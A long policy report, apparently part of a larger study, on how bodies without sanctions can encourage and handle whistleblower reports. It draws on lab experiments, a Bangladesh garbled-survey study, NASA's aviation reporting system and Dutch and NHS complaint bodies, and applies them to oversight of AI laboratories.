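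A false alarm does the most damage to the body's credibility with the public. Suppose people think the body is equally likely to be careful, with 90% of its findings correct, or careless, with 50% correct. After one wrong finding, they should put the chance that it is careful at only 17%, and it would take three correct findings in a row to raise that above 50%. A regulator that makes such a mistake can still compel a company to answer its next letter, but a body that can only publish relies on being believed. It therefore has good reason to check a report before publishing it, especially when only 53% of the reports it receives are true.

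If the body is too cautious, it publishes nothing, and the main effect is that fewer people report to it. An employee who sees no publications can't tell whether the body found nothing, never investigated or agreed to redactions. People with strong evidence may be the first to go elsewhere, because a lawyer or the Attorney General will take them seriously. The remaining reports will then be weaker on average, so the body will be more likely to raise a false alarm when it does publish.

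When a company ignores a correct finding, the public may still trust the body's accuracy, but the company learns that it can ignore the next one too, and employees see that the finding changed nothing. The body may even look wrong, because if a training run without proper monitoring has a 5% chance of ending in an accident, a company that ignores the warning will have no accident 19 times out of 20. To protect itself, the body should publish a claim that people can check, such as "the monitor was off for 40 hours", and keep it separate from any prediction of harm.

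Publishing what happened to past reports would help with all of these audiences. Ercole argues that when managers change often, each new one inherits files marked "unsubstantiated" without the reasons, so trusts the next report a little less. He proposes requiring hospital trusts to publish outcomes under their own names. An AI evaluator could publish how many reports it received, investigated, confirmed and left unresolved, provided the numbers were large enough that individuals couldn't be identified. Readers would still have to interpret the substantiation rate with care. If 53% of reports are true and investigators can prove four-fifths of the true ones, the rate will be 42%, and the other 58% will include reports of real hazards that nobody could prove.

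### Assumptions that may fail at AI companies

The example has 1,000 similar projects, but only a handful of companies build the most advanced models, and each does few training runs at the largest scale. An oversight body may so receive only three or four serious reports a year. It can infer little about the next report from averages, and it would need many years to learn what share of the reports it receives are false alarms.

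Investigators also won't always reach the right answer. Experts may disagree about whether a gap in monitoring is a hazard, and the company controls much of the evidence. The company can also change its behavior in response to the body. For example, if it knows that two matching reports trigger an inquiry, it can limit how many people see the whole system.

The most serious problem is that nobody knows what share of AI projects are hazardous. With the original reporting rates of 20% and 1%, a report is 69% credible if one project in ten has a hazard. Someone who thinks the share is 1% should consider the same report only 17% credible, and someone who thinks it is 30% should consider it 90% credible. People who trust the laboratories and people who fear them can therefore read the same report, reason correctly, and still disagree about whether to believe it. A log, or a test that others can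 repeat, would do more to reduce their disagreement than another report of the same kind.

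## Experiments on protecting people who report

Outside a laboratory, nobody knows how many hazards go unreported, so it is hard to tell whether protection brings in more true reports or only more false ones. Economists can test this by paying volunteers to play employers and employees on computers, because the software records all misconduct, including what nobody catches.

### Protection from dismissal in a laboratory

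Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2020), in *Whistleblower Protection*, had 648 people, nearly all students at the University of Hamburg, play a game about reporting misconduct. In each of 30 rounds, software sorted them into new groups of four: an employer, an employee, a prosecutor and a bystander. The employer could gain 50 points by breaking a fictitious law that protected the bystander. The employee knew whether the employer had broken the law and could ask the prosecutor to investigate. The prosecutor saw only whether the employee had asked. An investigation always revealed the truth, and a guilty employer was fined 60 points.

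The employer could then dismiss the employee, who would lose a wage of 40 points, and hire a replacement. About half of the employees were much less productive than the replacement, so the employer had a business reason to dismiss them. The others were more productive than the replacement, and dismissing one cost the employer 10 points. Without protection, employers still dismissed 30% of the more productive employees who had reported, compared with 1% of those who had kept quiet, which is a clearer measure of retaliation than surveys can provide.

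Other participants played under a rule that employers could not dismiss anyone who had reported, even if the report was false.

| Outcome | No protection | Every reporter protected |
|---|---|---|
| Productive employees who reported a guilty employer | 64% | 89% |
| Less productive employees who reported a guilty employer | 76% | 97% |
| Productive employees who reported an innocent employer | 14% | 38% |
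| Less productive employees who reported an innocent employer | 23% | 81% |
| Reports that were true | 71% | 58% |
| Reports the prosecutor investigated | 93% | 65% |
| Misconduct that went undetected | 29% | 38% |

Protection encouraged true reports, but it encouraged false ones even more. Employees who made false reports knew that the employer was innocent. The less productive ones could save their jobs by reporting. The productive ones were safe if they kept quiet, and in an earlier version of the paper, Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2017) examined why some of them reported anyway. Of 44 participants who had played a productive employee with an innocent employer, 16 never made a false report and 10 always did. Those 10 were more averse to risk on average, so they may have reported to protect themselves from dismissal, even though it almost never happened.

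The prosecutors' reaction undid the benefit. Given the game's payoffs, a prosecutor who cared only about money would investigate a report only if it was at least two-thirds likely to be true. Unprotected reports were just above that threshold and protected ones were below it, so selfish prosecutors would have stopped investigating altogether once employees had protection. Most prosecutors did not stop. In the 2017 analysis, prosecutors who gave away more money in a separate game were more likely to follow up a protected report.

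Protection did not reduce misconduct either. Employers with less productive employees broke the law 38% of the time without protection and 39% with it. Among employers with productive employees, the rate rose from 42% to 56%, though this could be due to chance. The size of the fine helps explain the result. Breaking the law earned an employer 50 points and risked a fine of 60, so it was profitable on average whenever the chance of detection was below 83%. The actual chance was 71% without protection and 62% with it.

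Protection worked somewhat better when Mechtenberg and colleagues removed the business reason for dismissing less productive employees. It raised the reporting of guilty employers from about half to more than 90%, and employers with less productive employees broke the law 32% of the time instead of 50%. But false reports still rose from about 5% to more than half, and prosecutors again investigated a smaller share of reports, 65% instead of 94%.

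### Protecting a belief or a proven fact

Mechtenberg and colleagues meant their protection rule to represent laws that, like California's SB 53, require only a reasonable belief. They compared it with a stricter rule that protected an employee only if an investigation confirmed the misconduct.

Under the strict rule, employees still reported most guilty employers: 92% of less productive employees did so, as did 80% of productive ones. False reports fell to 19% and 5%, respectively, and 76% of all reports were true. Employers with less productive employees broke the law 20% of the time, about half as often as under the looser rule. In 2017, Mechtenberg and colleagues concluded that a strict standard led to better outcomes, and they questioned the G20 countries' advice to make protection easy to get.

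The 2020 version no longer presents the strict rule as a policy to copy. In the game, an investigation settled the facts at once, while real employees can wait years for that to happen. The paper cites a German geriatric nurse who had truthfully reported her employer and lost in several German courts before the European Court of Human Rights ruled for her.

Unlike SB 53 and the EU whistleblower directive, the game's loose rule also protected people who knew they were lying. The experiment therefore probably overstates how many false reports a belief standard would attract.

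A strict standard would also hurt honest people who are unsure, and the game included no such people. If the researcher who found gaps in her company's monitoring is 60% sure that they are dangerous, and investigators can prove 80% of real dangers, she has a 48% chance of protection. One variation of the game came close to these odds by letting investigations miss 30% of misconduct. Prosecutors investigated 73% of reports, so truthful employees had only about a 51% chance of protection. They still reported 86% of the time if they were less productive and 76% if they were productive, but they were certain of what they had seen and had little to lose.

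False reports don't fully explain why prosecutors investigated less. Prosecutors followed up 79% of reports under the strict rule, compared with 93% without protection, even though reports under the strict rule were slightly more credible. They also followed up 79% under an intermediate rule that protected employees whenever prosecutors investigated, and only 54% of those reports were true. Prosecutors apparently distrusted protected reporters whatever the quality of their reports. Mechtenberg and colleagues suggest that prosecutors underestimated how informative the reports were. An AI evaluator's staff could make the same mistake, so they should track how often past reports proved true, even if they never publish the figures.

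### Deniability in a garment firm

A body that cannot impose sanctions cannot forbid an employer to dismiss someone for complaining, but it can make it harder to tell who complained. Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, tested one way of doing this at a large clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh. The firm's senior managers wanted to know how its supervisors treated workers and feared that they were seeing only a small part of the problem. Chassang had also co-written the model of intimidation in which random inquiries protect reporters.

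Outside working hours, a university research institute telephoned 2,245 workers from two denim plants. Interviewers asked workers whether their line supervisor had threatened, physically harmed or sexually harassed them in the past year, and read out examples of each. Workers knew that senior management would receive the overall results.

Some workers, chosen at random, simply answered yes or no. For others, the software altered some of the answers, a method called hard garbling. It selected two of every ten interviews in advance and recorded "yes" in those whatever the worker said, and it recorded the real answer in the other eight. Interviewers explained that a "yes" would always be recorded as a "yes", that the system would sometimes change a "no" to a "yes", and that nobody who complained would therefore be the only one. They then checked that the worker had understood.

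The altered answers hide individuals but not the overall rate. If *t* is the share of workers who really answer yes and π is the share of interviews selected for alteration, then:

recorded share = *t* + π(1 − *t*)

Rearranging gives the share who really said yes:

*t* = (recorded share − π) / (1 − π)

Suppose 66 of 1,000 workers say yes and 934 say no. The computer changes about 187 of the 934 to yes, which makes 253 in total. An analyst who sees only the 253 can subtract 0.2 from 0.253 and divide by 0.8 to recover the original 6.6%. A supervisor who saw a "yes" in one worker's record could be only 26% sure that she had complained, since 66 of the 253 really did, whereas with an ordinary survey he would be certain.

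The figures below are from results Boudreau and colleagues (2024) presented that December. The last column, calculated from their standard errors, shows the range in which the true increase probably lies.

| Type of harassment | Asked directly | With altered answers | Increase in percentage points | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | 9.9% | 14.4% | 4.5 | 0.5 to 8.6 |
| Physical | 1.5% | 5.9% | 4.4 | 0.8 to 7.9 |
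| Sexual | 1.8% | 6.6% | 4.8 | 1.1 to 8.4 |

The 2023 paper reports relative increases of 46% for threats, 288% for physical harassment and 269% for sexual harassment. The last two figures are so large partly because few workers reported harassment when asked directly. Only six or seven people in the comparison group of roughly 400 reported each of these two kinds. Reporting clearly rose, but the size of the increase is uncertain.

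Altering answers raised reports of threats by about 12 points among men and about 3 among women, and reports of sexual harassment by 9 points among men and 4 among women. These differences could largely be due to chance, since only a fifth of the workers were men.

The experiment has two weaknesses as a test of deniability. First, interviewers told workers in the altered group that it was "safe to report an issue" and that their answers were fully protected, but the script for direct questions had no such reassurance, so some of the effect may come from the reassurance rather than the random alteration of answers. Second, nobody checked whether the extra complaints were true. Boudreau and colleagues assume that workers don't invent harassment, which is reasonable given the stigma, but they acknowledge that workers could learn to falsely accuse well-behaved managers if the firm used the system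 permanently. Managers might also threaten harsher retaliation.

### Identifying details and trust

Interviewers did not ask some workers about their production team and supervisor. This tests whether people say more when their answers contain fewer clues to who they are. It is not quite a comparison of anonymous and named reports, because the institute had everyone's telephone number.

An early draft by Boudreau and colleagues (2022) reported that leaving out these details greatly increased reports of physical harassment. The effect was no longer significant in the 2023 paper or the later results. The 2024 estimate for physical harassment is an increase of 2.8 points, with a range from slightly below zero to more than 6, so the method may still help somewhat. It has a definite drawback, because an investigator who doesn't know the team can't tell whether one supervisor is responsible for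 many complaints.

Interviewers also tried to build trust with some workers by chatting about family and hobbies. This had no clear overall effect on reporting, though it may have made women slightly more willing to report sexual harassment and men less willing. Friendly lunches may therefore not be enough for an embedded evaluator to hear about problems.

The Hamburg experiment also varied whether the employer always learned about a report or learned about it only if the prosecutor investigated. Employees reported at similar rates under both rules. This is weak evidence about the effect of confidentiality, because employees could expect protection from dismissal in both cases.

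### Altered answers in a small AI team

Hard garbling suits a factory with thousands of workers better than a monitoring team of six, where one person's report gives an evaluator only weak evidence. Suppose the evaluator asks all six whether the monitoring was ever switched off during a training run, and the computer independently changes each "no" to "yes" with a 20% chance. The evaluator will see at least two yeses 67% of the time if one person answers yes, and 34% of the time if nobody does.

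The method works much better if deniability persuades several people to report. Four true yeses guarantee at least four recorded yeses, which the computer alone would produce less than 2% of the time. The garment study offers mixed evidence on whether several people would report. Boudreau and colleagues found that harassment was widespread among managers but that victims were often isolated in their teams. Colleagues on an AI team, by contrast, can see the same logs.

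A yes-or-no answer also leaves out most of what an AI evaluator needs. The researcher's report is valuable because she can explain which monitor failed and where to look, but those details would identify her no matter how many answers the computer changed. An evaluator could use a garbled survey to choose which teams to inspect, then look for the details in the records.

*Hard garbling methods for monitoring harassment at scale* (Boudreau, 2026), a registered follow-up study in factories, may provide more evidence on the method. It compares higher and lower rates of alteration and examines which rates workers prefer. A higher rate hides people better but makes the results less precise.

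### Rewards, approval and personal interest

Other experiments leave the risk of retaliation unchanged and vary what a person gains by reporting. In *Motivating Whistleblowers*, Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2020) ran a laboratory experiment in which employees decided whether to report a manager whose lawbreaking helped the firm but harmed society. Financial rewards made employees substantially more likely to report. The researchers found little sign that payment crowded out moral motives, which economists often worry about.

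They also told some participants that members of the public would judge their decision. This encouraged reporting in some conditions and discouraged it in others, depending on what the public knew about the harm. Public approval presumably helps most when people can see the danger, and few outsiders can see a gap in the monitoring of an unreleased model. An oversight body that wants public approval to encourage its sources may therefore have to explain the hazard to the public first.

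In a laboratory study by Schmolke and Utikal (2016), fines for staying silent increased reporting even more than rewards did. Simply telling people to report also worked, which is encouraging for bodies that can't pay or fine anyone. Anthropic's instruction to staff to share information with METR is one such command. The study also found that people harmed by the misconduct were more likely to report it than people who were unaffected or profited from it. AI employees with equity are often among those who profit, because a fast release may make their shares more valuable.

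Rewards can also backfire. Fiorin, in *Reporting Peers' Wrongdoing*, asked employees of the Afghan education ministry to report confidentially on whether their colleagues came to work. He varied whether they were paid for reporting an absence and whether they expected the report to have consequences, and he gave those in the consequential group examples of the penalties absent colleagues might face. He found that people can dislike being paid to harm others so much that a reward makes them report less. This could matter at an AI company, where the person responsible for a gap in the monitoring may be a friend of the employee who notices it.

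In *Whistleblowing*, a survey of the research, Bigus and Momsen (2023) also note that rewards give people stronger reasons to expose misconduct but may have unwanted side effects. A reporting-only body with a small budget is unlikely to offer large rewards anyway. Its cheaper options are to ask employees directly, explain publicly why a hazard matters, and tell people who report what will happen to the colleagues they mention.

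### Uncertain harm, equity and a recipient without sanctions

The Hamburg and Bangladesh experiments show that people report more when they are protected or can deny having reported. Both studies dealt with past events. The Hamburg employees knew whether their employer had broken the rule, and the garment workers knew what their supervisors had done to them. An AI researcher often has to judge whether a weakness could cause serious harm in the future. Protection might persuade her to report when she is 40% sure rather than wait until she is 80% sure. Reporting sooner could reveal a danger early or waste an evaluator's time. Neither experiment measured whether protection changes how sure people need to be before they report.

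The financial stakes in Hamburg were also small. Dismissal cost an employee 40 points, worth €2.67, and only three of the 30 rounds counted towards the final payment. An AI employee's equity can be worth far more. Larger stakes would probably deter more people from reporting, so protection could make a bigger difference, but they would also give employees more reason to doubt a promise of protection. The garment workers had real jobs to lose, although answering a survey is less risky than making a complaint that starts an inquiry.

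Neither experiment compared a recipient that could punish with one that could not. In Hamburg, a confirmed report always led to a fine. In Bangladesh, workers spoke to a research institute that had no power over supervisors, but the firm's managers could act on its overall findings. Fiorin's experiment comes closest to this comparison because he varied the expected consequences, but its reports were about colleagues' absences, not hazards.

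Researchers could test this by replacing the fine in the Hamburg game with a public announcement and keeping everything else the same. At the 62% detection rate under protection, the announcement would have to take more than 81 points from a guilty employer to make misconduct unprofitable on average, compared with the original fine of 60. A second version could replace the automatic ban on dismissal with confidentiality or altered answers.

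## Aviation's confidential reporting system

Since 1976, NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses pilots and enforces aviation rules. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics or anyone else can report a mistake or a hazard to ASRS. It can't punish anyone or order anyone to fix the problem, yet people have sent it more than two million reports.

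### Why the regulator gave the job to NASA

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain while approaching Dulles Airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), United told its own pilots, but no system existed for telling other airlines. *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Connell, 2016), a presentation by the system's director, adds that the FAA also knew about the near miss. If so, people had been willing to disclose the danger, but nobody had warned other airlines.

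The FAA started a reporting programme in spring 1975 and soon decided that someone else should run it. NASA's *The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems* explains that the FAA expected its enforcement role to discourage trust in the programme. NASA had no such role, and it wanted the reports for its research on human error. It began receiving them in April 1976, and the FAA provided most of the money. Connell told AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, that the rules built trust by naming NASA as the recipient rather than an unspecified third party.

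### How NASA handles a report

A pilot reported that a patch of concrete beside a runway at Los Angeles International Airport looked like a taxiway but led nowhere. An aircraft that turned onto it could run off the runway. In *ASRS Reporting*, Koteskey uses this report to show other pilots what the system can do.

The reporting form has a strip at the top for the reporter's name, address and telephone numbers. Two analysts read each report within five working days, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. They look for urgent hazards and put reports about the same event together. Most of the analysts are current or former pilots, controllers and mechanics, and NASA does not let them work for the FAA or an airline at the same time.

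If a report needs closer study, an analyst may call the reporter with questions. The analyst then removes names, companies and other identifying details, and makes the date and time less exact. NASA stamps the identification strip with the date, returns it to the reporter and destroys the original report. The report is confidential while analysts may need to ask questions, and anonymous afterwards. An AI evaluator could use the same method, so that a company that later subpoenaed the evaluator's files would not find the reporter's name.

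In January 2023, NASA sent the airport a notice about the concrete. The airport replied that the area met the standards, but that its markings could be hard to see in bad weather. It promised to repaint and enlarge the yellow X on the concrete and move it closer to the runway. Nobody had broken a rule, and NASA could not have forced the airport to act. The AI researcher's concern may not involve a broken rule either, but her managers could be harder to persuade than the airport was.

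### What the FAA promises

NASA protects a reporter's identity, but only the FAA can protect her from the FAA. Under a federal regulation, it may not use a report, or information derived from one, in an enforcement action unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the circular that governs the system, also promises to waive penalties when the FAA learns of a violation in some other way. The FAA can still find that a pilot broke the rules, but it will not fine her or suspend the certificate she needs to fly, as long as:

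- she broke the rule inadvertently;
- the event was not an accident or a crime, and did not show that she lacked the competence or qualifications to fly;
- the FAA has not found her in violation of its rules in the previous five years; and
- she can prove that she sent NASA a written report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when she knew or should have known about it.

Suppose a pilot misreads a chart on 1 June, enters restricted airspace and realises her mistake the same day. She reports it to NASA on 8 June. In July the FAA identifies her aircraft from radar records, and she produces the stamped strip. The FAA may record a violation, but it imposes no penalty. If she had waited until 20 June, the FAA could have suspended her certificate. She has to keep the strip safe because NASA has no copy. If the FAA records the violation, she can't use the waiver again for five years.

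| What she reports | Does NASA remove her name? | Can the FAA use the report against her? | Can it penalise her on other evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hazard that breaks no rule | Yes | No | There is nothing to penalise |
| An inadvertent violation, within 10 days | Yes | No | No, if she meets the other conditions |
| An inadvertent violation, after 10 days | Yes | No | Yes |
| A deliberate violation that isn't a crime | Yes | No | Yes |
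| An accident or a crime | No | Yes | Yes |

NASA forwards accident reports to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents. It forwards reports of crimes to the FAA and the Department of Justice. It leaves the reporter's name on both kinds of report. Air traffic controllers have a separate programme instead of the waiver.

The waiver gives pilots a selfish reason to report. AOPA's *NASA’s potentially complicating caveat*, by one of the association's lawyers, calls it a significant benefit that "can keep us flying". But the FAA says that its circular does not have the force of law, so it could presumably withdraw the waiver more easily than the regulation on using reports. The circular also doesn't stop an airline from dismissing a pilot if, despite NASA's confidentiality, it works out that she wrote a report.

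### How many reports arrive, and what happens to them

NASA received 106,087 reports in 2023. It expects about 126,000 a year, according to its *Supporting Statement*, a 2025 request to keep using its reporting forms. Airlines forward about 107,100 of these from their own reporting programmes, so only 15% come directly from the person reporting. The volume is therefore poor evidence that employees prefer an outside body to their employer. The airline programmes generally rest on an agreement between the airline, the pilots' union and the FAA that gives limited immunity to pilots who report. Employees who use an AI company's hotline have no similar agreement between their employer, a union and a regulator to protect them.

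Analysts read every report before deciding which to study, but fewer than 20% enter the database, according to the FAA's *Business Rules*, an undated guide to the data. At that rate, at most about 25,000 of the expected 126,000 reports would be added. Connell told the Flight Safety Foundation that NASA could not afford to select more because its funding was flat. Processing costs about $3 million a year, or roughly $24 per report. Even the most successful system of this kind therefore has limited investigative capacity.

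By April 2026 NASA had issued more than 8,150 alerts. That February it issued 36 alerts and received 8,846 reports, or about one alert for every 250 reports. Recipients don't have to act on an alert or reply to it. From 2006 to 2015, NASA issued 2,212 alerts and received 939 responses, according to Connell. In 32% of the responses, or about 300, the recipient said they had acted or started to act because of the alert. In another 15%, the recipient said they were already acting before it arrived, and in 22% the recipient disputed the facts. Some recipients may have fixed the problem without telling NASA.

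Recipients were more responsive at the start. Billings, Lauber and colleagues (1976) reported 130 alerts in the system's first quarter, with responses to 108 and action under way on 70. The comparison isn't exact because most later alerts were less urgent notices. Still, an AI evaluator that can only recommend changes should expect many to go unanswered, even if people respect it.

### What the numbers can't show

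The number of reports ASRS receives depends on how much people fly, how willing they are to report and how many airlines forward reports, as well as how often near misses occur. It therefore doesn't measure the rate of near misses. It doesn't measure how often aircraft crash either, because the system excludes accidents. Reports fell by 39% between 2019 and 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet, but that doesn't mean each flight became safer.

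NASA called the 2023 increase in reports a sign of a "healthy safety culture", according to AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’*. A decrease can also seem like a good sign. Reports to programmes run by the Air Charter Safety Foundation (ACSF) fell from 210 in January 2025 to 146 in June, and ACSF's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* listed better safety and lower participation among the possible reasons. The number of reports to an AI company's hotline would be just as ambiguous.

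The waiver also affects who reports and what they report. A pilot has most reason to file when she has broken a rule and thinks someone noticed. NASA warns that voluntary reports are not a representative sample, though people sometimes treat them as one. In February 2026, airline and air taxi pilots filed 4,695 reports and mechanics filed 260, but pilots don't necessarily meet 18 times as many hazards. Charles Billings, one of the system's founders, thought the reports were valuable for the stories people told, not for "counting adverse events".

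NASA credits ASRS with contributing to several safety improvements, including the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which limits distractions for pilots during critical parts of a flight. The claim is plausible, but NASA is judging its own programme and concedes that nobody can know how many accidents the reports prevented. When NASA asked for public comments in 2025, it received 640 and described them as overwhelmingly supportive. People who value the system were probably more likely to comment, so the comments are better evidence of users' loyalty than of the system's effect on crashes. Some commenters wanted NASA to do more to find trends in the data and tell pilots about them.

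The record on confidentiality is stronger. The FAA says there has been no breach under NASA's management, and a leak affecting many pilots would have been hard to hide for 50 years. But that record wouldn't include cases where colleagues recognised a pilot from her report in the database.

### CHIRP, CIRAS and the employer's promise

Britain has had a similar aviation system, CHIRP, since 1982. British railway workers can use CIRAS, which started in Scotland in the 1990s and now also takes concerns from other transport workers. Both pass a worker's concern to the company without naming her. A train driver who complains about exhausting shifts usually has more to fear from her employer than from a regulator, so a waiver of the regulator's penalties would do little to protect her. Compared with an American pilot, she is in a position more like an AI researcher's, and she depends more on her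 manager not guessing who complained.

NASA also runs a confidential reporting system for American railways and expects it to receive about 4,000 reports a year. Railway companies sign agreements with the Federal Railroad Administration, and NASA says that people who report can be protected from action by their employer as well as from fines. An AI company could likewise promise not to discipline an employee for anything she reports in good faith to a named outside body. The promise would need to be legally enforceable, but it would help her more than confidentiality if only a few people could have written the report.

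### Whether the model would work for AI laboratories

Aviation has become a popular model for reporting AI incidents. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) uses ASRS as its example of how confidentiality can encourage reporting. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) suggests that confidential reporting could make companies less afraid of harming their reputations. *Beyond Training* (2026) endorses a proposal by Chatzipanagiotis to separate incident reporting under the EU's AI Act from liability and to set up independent investigators. It warns that unless operators, regulators and investigators are separate organisations, companies tend to suppress reports and regulators tend to politicise them.

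These proposals mainly concern accidents and near misses that a company might otherwise hide, whereas the researcher who found gaps in her company's monitoring wants to challenge its decision. *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System*, a presentation by the system's director (Hooey, 2021), states that ASRS is not "A Whistleblowing System". It studies why things go wrong, not who is to blame. An engineer who forgot to switch a monitor back on after a weekend would fit the model well, but a researcher who accuses her managers of knowingly accepting a danger would fit it badly, because her report is about what particular people chose to do.

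ASRS is most useful when similar events happen in many places. AI has fewer recorded events, though the number is growing. As of May 2024, one public database of AI incidents had 905 entries and another had 657, according to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025). Both accept reports from anyone but offer no incentive to report. Failures of AI agents may suit this kind of reporting system better than disputes about a single training run. If the problem behind the Hugging Face attack is as common as OpenAI says, an early warning from one laboratory could have helped the others, as United's warning could have helped TWA.

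Pilots and airlines also share an interest in learning from mistakes. A pilot may die in an accident she fails to prevent, and an airline gains little from a competitor's crash. Unions and companies helped design ASRS through an advisory committee and encouraged its use. AI laboratories also share an interest in avoiding a disaster, which could bring strict regulation for all of them. But they compete over the technology that a useful report might describe, so a report could reveal trade secrets even with the company's name removed.

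The waiver is harder to transfer. An AI engineer has no licence that a regulator could suspend, and California's SB 53 penalises the company for breaking its safety framework, not the engineer. The Attorney General could offer leniency to companies that promptly report near misses. That might bring more incidents to light, but it would not stop a manager from punishing the employee who revealed one. Engineers need their employers to promise not to punish them for reporting, as railway workers' employers have, and a regulator willing to enforce that promise.

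She is also easier to identify than a pilot, because fewer people could have written her report. NASA can remove an airline's name and make the date less exact, and thousands of pilots could still have written the report. An AI hazard may be known to only six people, as in the example of the switched-off monitor. Making the description vague enough to protect them might leave only the fact that a large developer had a gap in its monitoring, which is too little for anyone to work out a fix.

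A single recipient for all the laboratories could reduce this problem by combining similar reports and publishing one description without company names. Like NASA, it would need experts who could recognise the same failure in differently worded accounts. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* warns that attackers could use false reports to distract regulators from real incidents, so the recipient would also need safeguards against them. If only one laboratory had a particular failure, the recipient would have no similar reports to combine. It could warn that laboratory privately, but the managers would then know that one of their staff had reported it.

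## Complaint bodies that can only investigate and recommend

NASA's system suits reports of honest mistakes. The researcher who thinks her managers knowingly accepted gaps in the monitoring is accusing them, so whoever hears her complaint has to decide between her account and theirs. Public bodies in several fields have investigated accusations for years without the power to punish anyone. Their records give some idea of how long investigations take, how often the bodies uphold complaints and what happens to the people who complain.

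### The Dutch Whistleblowers Authority

The Netherlands opened its Whistleblowers Authority, the Huis voor Klokkenluiders, in July 2016. It advises employees who suspect wrongdoing that affects the public, and it can investigate both the wrongdoing and any retaliation. No other Dutch authority with a legal duty to receive such reports can investigate retaliation. But the Whistleblowers Authority can't fine employers or order them to reinstate someone.

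The Dutch Whistleblowers Authority started badly. In their review for the government, *Evaluatie Wet Huis voor klokkenluiders*, van Mil, Reijerman and colleagues (2020) described large backlogs, disordered administration and a board that had resigned at the end of 2017. They couldn't tell whether the law that created the authority had worked, partly because nobody had measured how often employers retaliated before it took effect. AI companies could avoid this problem by surveying their staff about retaliation before letting evaluators in.

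Huis voor Klokkenluiders' *Jaarverslag 2025* (2026) records 697 requests for advice in 2025, up from 467 the year before. Most did not concern whistleblowing as the law defines it. Of the 686 requests the Authority closed, 28% came from people with no working relationship to the organisation concerned, such as patients, and 15% were personal disputes with an employer. It classed only 41 cases that year as suspected wrongdoing in the legal sense.

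Sometimes contact from an oversight body is enough to get a problem fixed. A school employee had reported that a chemistry classroom broke fire safety rules, and the school did nothing until the Authority contacted it, after which it complied. An AI company might fix a gap in its monitoring just as easily, but the school was breaking a rule that anyone could look up, and the company might not be.

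Formal investigations are much rarer. Requests for them rose from 28 in 2024 to 93 in 2025. The Authority completed 43 assessments of whether to investigate, and none led to an investigation. Many of these requests fell outside its powers or concerned private disputes, so the 35 people who made them were not necessarily wrong about the facts. It finished one investigation that year, which found that a ministry had broken the rules on equal treatment of agency workers.

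The Authority's queue also grew, from seven requests for investigation at the start of 2025 to 50 at the end. A minister told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that the law allows six weeks to decide whether a request is admissible and a year to investigate, and that the work regularly takes longer. People who wanted only advice waited up to six weeks in late summer 2025, although the target was five days. An AI training run could end before the Authority had given advice or finished an investigation.

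The Authority does not contact the employer while it decides whether to investigate, so it does not expose people whose requests it rejects. This practice would suit an AI evaluator. Apollo, however, may have to ask OpenAI to confirm a claim before publishing it. The drawback of the Authority's approach is that it relies at this stage on documents the employee supplies. Taking such documents out of an AI company could give the company a reason to dismiss a researcher.

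The Authority's best-known figure is its chairman's statement to parliament that nine in ten whistleblowers experience some form of retaliation. The figure comes from the whistleblower cases the Authority closed in 2025, of which 88% (about 36 of 41) involved retaliation. In a quarter of cases the retaliation was dismissal. These 41 people had problems serious enough to pass the Authority's screening and lasting enough to need its help, so their experience is a poor guide to the risk for everyone who reports. The problem was at least partly solved in 36.5% of the closed cases. In another 36.5% the Authority had no more advice to give, and 5% of reporters gave up because of the strain.

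### Why the Authority still has no sanctions

The Dutch parliament voted in 2022 to let the Authority punish employers, but the provisions have never taken effect. Ministerie van BZK's *Stand van zaken klokkenluidersdossier* (2025), a letter from the interior minister, explains why. A legal study found that lawmakers had set no maximum fine and had defined some offences too vaguely. They had also let the same department investigate and punish, which was legally untenable according to the study. And they had tried to penalise employers for ignoring the Authority's recommendations, which are by nature not binding.

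The minister plans a bill that would let the Authority enforce the duties to have an internal reporting procedure and to tell staff about it, and punish people who fail to protect a reporter's identity. But she did not yet want the Authority to enforce the ban on retaliation, preferring to see first whether free legal help was enough. The Authority says it needs "teeth", and the trade union federation FNV also wanted it to have enforcement powers. Employers objected that they might be punished twice for the same conduct.

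This history suggests that it would be hard to start an AI oversight body without sanctions and add them later. Investigators who have spent years promising confidential advice can't simply start issuing fines. The body may need a separate department, new rules of evidence and a clear list of offences, and employers will have time to organise against these changes.

The free legal help is easier to copy. Since February 2024, the Authority has been able to refer reporters to a state-funded lawyer, whatever their income or savings. It referred 38 people in 2025. According to Ministerie van BZK's *Brief van de minister van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2026), a review found that people who used the help valued it and felt better able to defend their rights, but few reporters knew it existed. Almost nobody had tried the free mediation, so the reviewers could not judge it. California's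 SB 53 lets an employee recover her lawyers' fees only if she wins. A fund for legal help would support her from the first threatening letter, and a body that can only investigate and recommend could run one, because doing so requires no power over the company.

### Guardians inside England's health service

After Sir Robert Francis's 2015 review of how England's National Health Service (NHS) treated staff who raised concerns, NHS organisations appointed internal Freedom to Speak Up guardians to receive such concerns. A small National Guardian's Office trained the guardians, collected data from them and studied why some groups of staff kept quiet. Guardians take a concern to the people who can deal with it and press for an answer, but they can't discipline a manager who refuses to give one.

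The number of cases guardians received rose from 7,087 in 2017/18 to 38,158 in 2024/25, according to the National Guardian's Office's last annual report, *Annual Report April 2025* (2026). In the following six months, 17% of cases concerned patient safety and 42% concerned inappropriate attitudes and behaviour. A guardian at an AI laboratory would probably also hear more about bad managers than about faulty monitoring, and would need a technical colleague to identify the reports that described a hazard.

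The report gives no substantiation rate, because a guardian's job is to get a concern answered, not to rule on it. It also omits the usual length of a case. The guardian's role makes the service pleasant for someone who wants a problem fixed without a trial, but outsiders can't tell how often the problem was real or whether anyone fixed it.

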